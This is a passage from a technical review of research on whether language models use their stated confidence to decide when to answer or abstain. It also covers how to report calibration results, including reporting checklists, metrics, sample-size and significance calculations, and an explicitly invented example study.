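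The models almost never abstained, even at penalties where answering was worthwhile only above 90% confidence. Their average confidence, ECE, Brier score and accuracy–rejection area stayed about the same as the penalty rose, so their confidence was as informative as before, but they didn't act on it. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

The researchers then applied the threshold to the stated confidence themselves. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's score from −0.54 to −0.09 (in points divided by 1 + λ). All ten models improved but still scored below zero, which is what a model would score by never answering. The improvement shows that the models should have abstained more, but it is weak evidence about whether their confidence could pick out the right answers. The results on GPQA Diamond are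 better evidence. Applying the threshold there raised GPT-5-nano's score, averaged over all penalties, from 0.16 to 0.26.

Another of their measures, policy consistency, is the share of decisions that agree with the threshold rule given the model's stated confidence. It could be badly misleading in a training study. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in everything and always answers. With a 4-point penalty for errors, its consistency is 100%. If training teaches it to state an accurate 60% but it still always answers, its consistency drops to zero, even though its confidence has improved and its behaviour hasn't changed. The points it earns would stay the same, as they should.

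### Decisions that do follow confidence

Other experiments suggest that models do use their confidence when deciding whether to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions and measured GPT-4o's token confidence. They then asked the questions again with an option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them, and its earlier confidence predicted these abstentions far better than the difficulty or wording of the questions did. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that models abstained more often on questions they had previously got wrong, by 3 to 22 percentage points, in every combination of model and dataset.

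GPT-4o still used its confidence inefficiently. Abstaining raised its accuracy on the remaining questions only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Its token confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of questions, so withholding the same number of answers, starting with the least confident, should have raised accuracy to roughly 94%. This estimate assumes that confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers. The prompt may partly explain the shortfall, because it included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, when all of them did.

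To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they pushed the activations towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when they pushed them towards high confidence. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the direction they pushed in may represent a general tendency to abstain as well as confidence in the answer. They derived that direction by contrasting cases with a large and a small gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the abstain option.

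Models abstained more often when the prompt set a higher confidence threshold, but they did not follow the threshold accurately. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%, though its confidence was well above the threshold. Gemma's abstention rate barely changed with the threshold until the researchers tried 20 rewordings of the prompt and chose the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold.

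These results are compatible with the failure Wang, Zhou and colleagues reported. A model may abstain more readily when it is less confident, yet be unable to work out from the penalty how confident it should be before answering. Results also depend on the prompt and the model, since GPT-5 changed its answers considerably when Servajean and Servajean described one of the answers as risky. An intervention could improve either the model's use of its confidence or its ability to derive the threshold, and stating the penalty in one test and the threshold in another would help to show which.

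### Two games without self-report

A model asked for its confidence may imitate how people talk about confidence. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided this with two games adapted from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can decline a difficult trial. He tested 17 models on scientific and factual questions they had already answered.

In the Delegate Game, the model first sees how a teammate did on a set of questions. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, with the goal of maximising the team's score. The best rule is to delegate whenever the model's chance of being right is below the teammate's accuracy. If the discriminating model had a teammate who was right 60% of the time, it could keep the 50 questions on which it was 90% confident and delegate the rest. The team would get about 75 out of 100 right,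 compared with 60 for either partner alone.

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team outscored the better partner, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Ackerman also measured whether models chose to answer questions themselves more often when they had originally got them right, after controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as subject and length. This partial correlation was at most about 0.3. It reached nearly 0.5 when he replaced correctness with the spread of the model's original token probabilities, so part of the weakness is in the confidence signal rather than in how models use it. Models also followed misleading cues. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often, even though they were better than average at them.

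In the Second Chance Game, the model sees an old question again and learns that its previous answer was wrong, but doesn't see that answer. A model that can predict what it would say can avoid repeating it. For comparison, Ackerman told the model in other trials that its answer had been lost. A model that predicted itself perfectly would change its answer more often when told it was wrong than when told it was lost, but the best models showed only about half of that increase. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both sets of multiple-choice questions that he couldn't explain by random choice, picking implausible options or added noise.

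The Delegate Game would suit a training study because a model can't raise its team's score just by stating lower confidence. The score would also rise if training made the model more accurate or more willing to delegate to a strong teammate, so researchers would need to report both of these changes. The Second Chance Game instead measures how well a model predicts its own answer. A model could do this perfectly without knowing whether the answer was right, so results in this game wouldn't count against an intervention meant to improve confidence.

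### Keeping and withdrawing answers

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* tries to separate monitoring from control with 524 questions in six areas, which Cacioli gave to 20 models. In five of the areas, the model answers, then chooses to keep or withdraw its answer, and then decides whether to bet on it. The main measure is

Withdraw delta = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

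Five models, four of them versions of Gemini, kept at least 95% of their answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers, although nearly all of them were right. Eight models were selective, with average deltas of 21 to 39 points.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average delta, 39 points, but that average depends heavily on two wrong answers. They were its only errors on the 88 questions of the executive-function task, where it had a delta of 93 points and an accuracy of 97.7%. Without that task, its average would be 26. Delta also depends on how readily a model withdraws its answers. A model with a type 2 d′ of 1 would have a delta of 34 points if it withdrew half of its wrong answers, but only 6 if it withdrew 7% of them. Training that made a model more willing to withdraw answers could therefore raise its delta without improving its monitoring.

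The benchmark also doesn't fully separate monitoring from control. Cacioli interprets the models that keep everything as consistent with monitoring without control, but a model with no monitoring would also keep everything. Only a separate measure of confidence on the same questions could distinguish the two cases.

The sixth area tests control before answering. The model can answer directly for full credit if it is right, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Sonnet answered 98.6% of these questions directly, and Cacioli concludes that it monitors its answers without regulating its choices. But even if a hint guaranteed a right answer, taking one would earn more credit than answering directly only when the model had less than a 50% chance of being right on its own. Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit, so answering almost everything directly was close to the best policy.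 Questions that the model often gets wrong would be a fairer test of control.

### Training studies that measured decisions

A few training studies have used decisions as an outcome. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first trained a model with 4 billion parameters to obey a confidence threshold given in the prompt. It learned to refuse more often, but its refusals hardly depended on the threshold. They then trained it on mathematics with a reward equivalent to RLCR's and withheld any answer whose stated confidence fell below the threshold. On 100 hard problems with a 50% threshold, this produced the correct decision (giving a right answer or withholding a wrong one) 78% of the time, compared with 39% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Never answering would have scored about 60%, so refusing every question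 would not have matched the result.

The improvement from training didn't carry over to SimpleQA in a useful form. Training raised AUROC there from 0.56 to 0.70 and the share of correct decisions from 14% to 54%, and the researchers describe this as a transferable skill. But the model got only 5.8% of the questions right, so declining every question would have been the correct decision 94% of the time.

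Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, made decisions their main outcome. They trained Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning to answer or abstain at three stated thresholds and tested it at two others, 65% and 85%. They also left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector to decide which of its answers to release. A simpler baseline applied Platt scaling to the original model's P(True). A right answer earned 1 minus the threshold, and a wrong one lost the threshold:

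| Method | TriviaQA: points per question | TriviaQA: coverage | TriviaQA: risk | Natural Questions: points per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's own choice | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement-learning version | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 |
| Platt-scaled P(True) | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 |
| Never answering | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

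Reinforcement learning produced far better decisions than the original model made, but no version of it outscored Platt scaling on TriviaQA. The selector did better than both. On Natural Questions, the selector raised AUROC from 0.65 to 0.79 and lowered the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.17 relative to the Platt-scaled baseline, but never answering would have scored higher. Terven and colleagues had fitted the selector's recalibration curve on TriviaQA, and on Natural Questions 46% of the answers released at the 65% threshold were wrong, when at most 35% should have been. Strict grading explains part of the shortfall, but correcting the grades on the answers that a person had reviewed only raised the score to −0.004.

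Other researchers now train models on the decision itself. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a model for giving right answers confidence above a threshold and wrong answers confidence below it. The threshold is the one that keeps the model's error rate within a chosen limit. Coverage at that error rate is therefore a natural score to report, but a gain shows only that the training achieved its target. The Delegate Game, or a penalty stated in a new form, would test whether the model had learned to use its confidence in decisions it wasn't trained on.

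## Proposed standards for comparable reports

Published studies often leave out details that readers need to compare their results. Of the twelve studies that Kim and Kang reviewed, only five linked to code for the methods they evaluated. Kim and Kang read nine of the studies twice, and on the second reading they changed four of their judgements about what those studies specified. In 2026, three groups of researchers each proposed reporting standards for a different purpose.

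### Three proposals

Kim and Kang's checklist is for studies that compare verbalized confidence with token confidence. The last column of the table below adapts it to studies that measure a model before and after training.

| Item | What to report | Before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Generating prompt | The prompt and decoding settings that produced the answer | Both prompts, if they differ |
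| Scored answer | That the token confidence and the grade both refer to the model's own answer | The same check for both models |
| Scoring context | The full prompt behind the token confidence, and where the answer starts | The same context for both models |
| Token combination | How the token probabilities become one number | The same rule for both models |
| Correctness rule | The grading rule and answer format | The grader's error rate for each model |
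| Metrics | AUROC or another ranking score beside ECE | Brier skill score as well |
| ECE estimator | The estimator and its bins | The number of answers in each bin |
| Uncertainty | Paired intervals, with no winner named unless they support one | Paired intervals for the change |
| Supplied answer | The source and exact wording of any answer the researchers supply for rating | Needed if the trained model rates the old model's answers |

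The second item is needed because some studies measure the probability of the reference answer instead of the model's own. When Kim and Kang tried this in the "Guess:" context, average AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.783. Such a score can't be used in practice because computing it requires the answer key.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) wrote *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* for researchers who don't study confidence. They found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They want every benchmark result to include a calibration score, leaderboards to add a column for it, and reviewers to treat its absence as a flaw comparable to missing training settings. They also ask researchers to state which confidence signal they tested, but don't recommend a particular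 calibration score.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for agents that estimate, at each step of a multi-step task, whether the whole task will succeed. Researchers would report a calibration error, a proper score such as the Brier score, and a ranking score such as AUROC. They would also report the signed gap between confidence and success at each step, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out when steps are pooled. In one test on 300 HotpotQA questions, the agent's confidence was 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Recalibrating on all the steps together cut the overall error from 0.125 to 0.028 but barely changed the late overconfidence.

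The protocol also includes a baseline that predicts the outcome using only the number of steps the agent has taken so far. It must not use the run's total number of steps, because long runs usually fail and the total would reveal information about the outcome. On simulated household tasks, this baseline had an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 0.53 for the agent's stated confidence.

### One headline score or a profile

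A single column is easy to add to a leaderboard, and it stops researchers from emphasising whichever of several scores improved. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's opening example shows the risk of choosing ECE for that column. They compare two models that are both right 90% of the time and prefer the one whose confidence is lower when it is wrong. ECE could favour the other model if that model reports the same confidence for every answer.

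Lin and colleagues prefer a profile, and one of their results supports this preference well. On the household tasks, Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.29, so it tended to be higher in runs that failed. Recalibration brought the calibration error below 0.001 by making the confidence almost constant. Calibration error alone would have ranked this useless signal first of the four they compared.

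Oliveira also reports separate scores instead of a composite, since an average can hide overconfidence in a narrow area. Cacioli recommends reporting metacognitive information alongside ECE, with results for each subject. The two approaches are compatible if researchers choose one main score before they see the results and publish the others beside it. The Brier skill score is a good choice for a training study because poor calibration and poor discrimination both lower it.

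### How many questions and training runs

Suppose researchers train an open model to state its confidence better and test it on 2,000 new questions. The Brier score is 0.234 for the original model after recalibration and 0.200 for the trained model. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question, because both tend to find the same questions hard. For each question, the researchers subtract the trained model's squared error from the recalibrated model's, which gives a difference d:

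Standard error = √(variance of d / number of questions)

If the squared errors have variances of 0.0169 and 0.0425 and a correlation of 0.5, then

Variance of d = 0.0169 + 0.0425 − 2 × 0.5 × √(0.0169 × 0.0425) = 0.0326

The standard error is 0.0040, and the 95% interval for the improvement runs from 0.026 to 0.042. The same formula gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a given difference:

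Questions = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of d / difference²

Detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 2,560 questions. Without pairing, the variance is 0.0594 and each model would need about 4,660.

These formulas assume that the questions are independent. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Reworded versions of a question and repeated answers to it cause the same problem, so researchers should resample whole groups of related questions or answers.

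AUROC depends on the smaller of the two groups of answers. For an AUROC near 0.75, with confidence following bell curves of equal width, the variance is roughly

0.058 × (1 / right answers + 1 / wrong answers)

The 95% margin on AUROC is about ±0.02 with 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers, but about ±0.08 when the same number of questions yields 1,960 right and 40 wrong. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.884 for 83 supported claims and five false ones. It rightly treats this figure as descriptive only, since a similar calculation gives a margin of about ±0.15.

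To detect an AUROC gain of 0.05 with 80% probability, researchers would need about 510 right and 510 wrong answers if the two estimates have a correlation of 0.3. Even with unlimited right answers, they would need about 255 wrong ones. A study of heart patients, *Which score best predicts new-onset AF after primary PCI in STEMI?*, gives a minimum of 72 patients with new-onset AF for the same difference. Under the formula above, 72 would be enough only if the correlation were about 0.8. Two risk scores for the same patients may well be that closely correlated, but a model's confidence before and after training may not be.

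DeLong's test is a common way to compare two AUROCs. *Pinocchio* (2026) applies it to confidence methods tested on the same 1,953 examples. The test assumes that both methods rate the same set of right and wrong answers, but training can change which answers are right. A paired bootstrap avoids this problem. Kim and Kang resample the questions 10,000 times and recompute both scores on each resample. If the comparison includes a recalibrated model, researchers should also refit its recalibration curve on each resample. For the recalibrated agent on HotpotQA, refitting widened Lin and colleagues' interval for the calibration error from 0.018–0.076 to 0.017–0.133.

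All these intervals describe one trained model, and training with a different random seed would produce a different model. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) therefore averages five independently trained versions and lists their seeds. In the invented study, suppose five runs have Brier scores of 0.193, 0.196, 0.200, 0.203 and 0.208. The standard error of their mean is 0.0026. Accounting for variation between runs as well as the sampling of questions widens the interval for the improvement slightly, to 0.025–0.044.

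Studies with several metrics and datasets also need to correct for the number of comparisons. With twelve independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one result below p = 0.05 is 46%. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 12, the next with 0.05 / 11, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. In Lin and colleagues' HotpotQA test, five of twelve intervals excluded zero, but only two differences remained significant after this correction.

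Correcting for multiple comparisons matters even on large benchmarks. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed nine models' accuracy on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. After correction for all 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant.

### Registered plans and released answers

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before seeing the results. It prevents researchers from choosing the analysis that looks best afterwards, but they can still choose a poor measure. Cacioli's registered plan for his study of four open models specified the M-ratio, which he later found unsuitable for open questions.

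Because he had kept every answer, he could correct both the measure and the grades without running the models again. For one model, the original grader had missed 53% of the answers that people judged correct, and for another it had missed 26%. He has released the data, the code and 1,830 human grades, so anyone can test a better grader on the same answers.

Few studies follow their plans exactly, so a list of changes is useful. *Wrong with Confidence* lists nine, including a second round of data collection and 247 recoded grades. The researchers also admit they kept no record of how the raters settled disagreements. Oliveira describes his registration as retroactive, and he set the thresholds for two scoring penalties after seeing the data. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) states that none of its claims were registered in advance.

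Readers can check much less from aggregate scores than from individual answers. They can work out RLCR's skill score on HotpotQA from the accuracy and Brier scores that Damani and colleagues published, but they can't compute a paired interval or recalibrate the baseline. Chandrahas had to use a less powerful unpaired test because the models' results on individual MMLU questions were not public.

The evalci program takes a table with one row per answer, listing the question, model and score. If the score is the squared error, the program runs a paired test on the Brier score. AUROC needs separate code because it isn't an average over questions. For confidence studies, the released file should also contain the full reply, the extracted answer, the grade, the confidence and the training run.

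### A complete report for an invented method

The results below belong to the invented study. The researchers fitted the recalibration on 1,000 separate questions, which replaced 95% with 66% and 80% with 46%. They used the same values on the out-of-domain test. These counts are enough to recompute every score, though not the paired intervals:

| Model | Stated confidence | Right answers, same kind of questions | Right answers, out of domain |
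|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 910 of 1,400 | 530 of 1,000 |
| Original | 80% | 290 of 600 | 220 of 500 |
| Trained | 90% | 510 of 600 | 288 of 400 |
| Trained | 70% | 455 of 700 | 312 of 600 |
| Trained | 40% | 245 of 700 | 165 of 500 |

The last column compares the trained model with the recalibrated original. Its intervals account for the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs.

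| Test | Score | Original | Recalibrated original | Trained | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind | Accuracy | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.5% | 0.5 points (−0.5 to 1.5) |
| | ECE | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.05 | – |
| | Brier score | 0.327 | 0.234 | 0.200 | −0.034 (−0.042 to −0.026) |
| | Brier skill score | −0.36 | 0.02 | 0.16 | – |
| | AUROC | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.16 (0.13 to 0.18) |
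| Out of domain | Accuracy | 50.0% | 50.0% | 51.0% | 1.0 points (−0.4 to 2.4) |
| | ECE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.14 | – |
| | Brier score | 0.409 | 0.260 | 0.251 | −0.009 (−0.019 to 0.001) |
| | Brier skill score | −0.64 | −0.04 | 0.00 | – |
| | AUROC | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.12 (0.09 to 0.15) |

Recalibration alone lowers ECE more than training does, so the evidence for training is its better Brier score and AUROC. Out of domain, the trained model still ranks its answers better, but its percentages are too high and its advantage in Brier score is uncertain. The table gives no interval for ECE because, as Sun and colleagues found, ordinary bootstrap intervals are unreliable when the error is close to zero.

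The rest of the report describes the protocol:

| Line | Entry | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Open model with 8 billion parameters; exact version listed | Low |
| Prompt and decoding | Full text, including the chat template; temperature 0 | Low |
| Confidence signal | Percentage from 0 to 100, stated after the answer | Low |
| Missing values | Asked again after 31 original and 4 trained replies without a percentage | Low |
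| ECE estimator | One group for each stated value | Low |
| Recalibration | One new value for each stated value, fitted on 1,000 graded answers | Low to moderate |
| Out-of-domain test | 1,500 medical questions; training used general knowledge | Moderate |
| Grading | Language model; people checked 200 answers from each model and found that it rejected 3% of right answers before training and 2% after | High |
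| Training runs | Five, with seeds listed; Brier scores 0.193–0.208 on the same kind of questions and 0.243–0.262 out of domain | Usually the highest |
| Registered plan | Main outcome: Brier difference from the recalibrated original; Holm correction for the other comparisons | Low |
| Release | All questions, replies, grades and confidence values | Low, if licences allow |

The scores take seconds to compute once the answers are graded. Recalibration may need few extra labels. In Lin and colleagues' HotpotQA test, 25 graded runs improved calibration in about three quarters of resamples, and 200 did so almost every time. Five training runs of ConfTuner would take about twenty minutes, but five runs of reinforcement learning on a large model could be too expensive. Researchers who can train only once should say so and limit their claim to that model.

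### Closed models

Most providers of leading closed models don't release token probabilities, as Oliveira notes. Outside researchers therefore can't test token confidence or train a probe on these models' internal activations. They can still test stated confidence or agreement between sampled answers, and they can recalibrate either with graded answers.

Researchers have less control over the rest of the protocol. For each open model, Kim and Kang list the exact version and any default instructions that its chat template adds to the prompt. A company can change such settings in a closed model without telling its users. Lin and colleagues record that they used Gemini 3.1 Pro on 28 August 2026, so readers at least know when the test took place. If the company later withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the test, and outsiders can check the results only if the researchers have released the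 model's answers.
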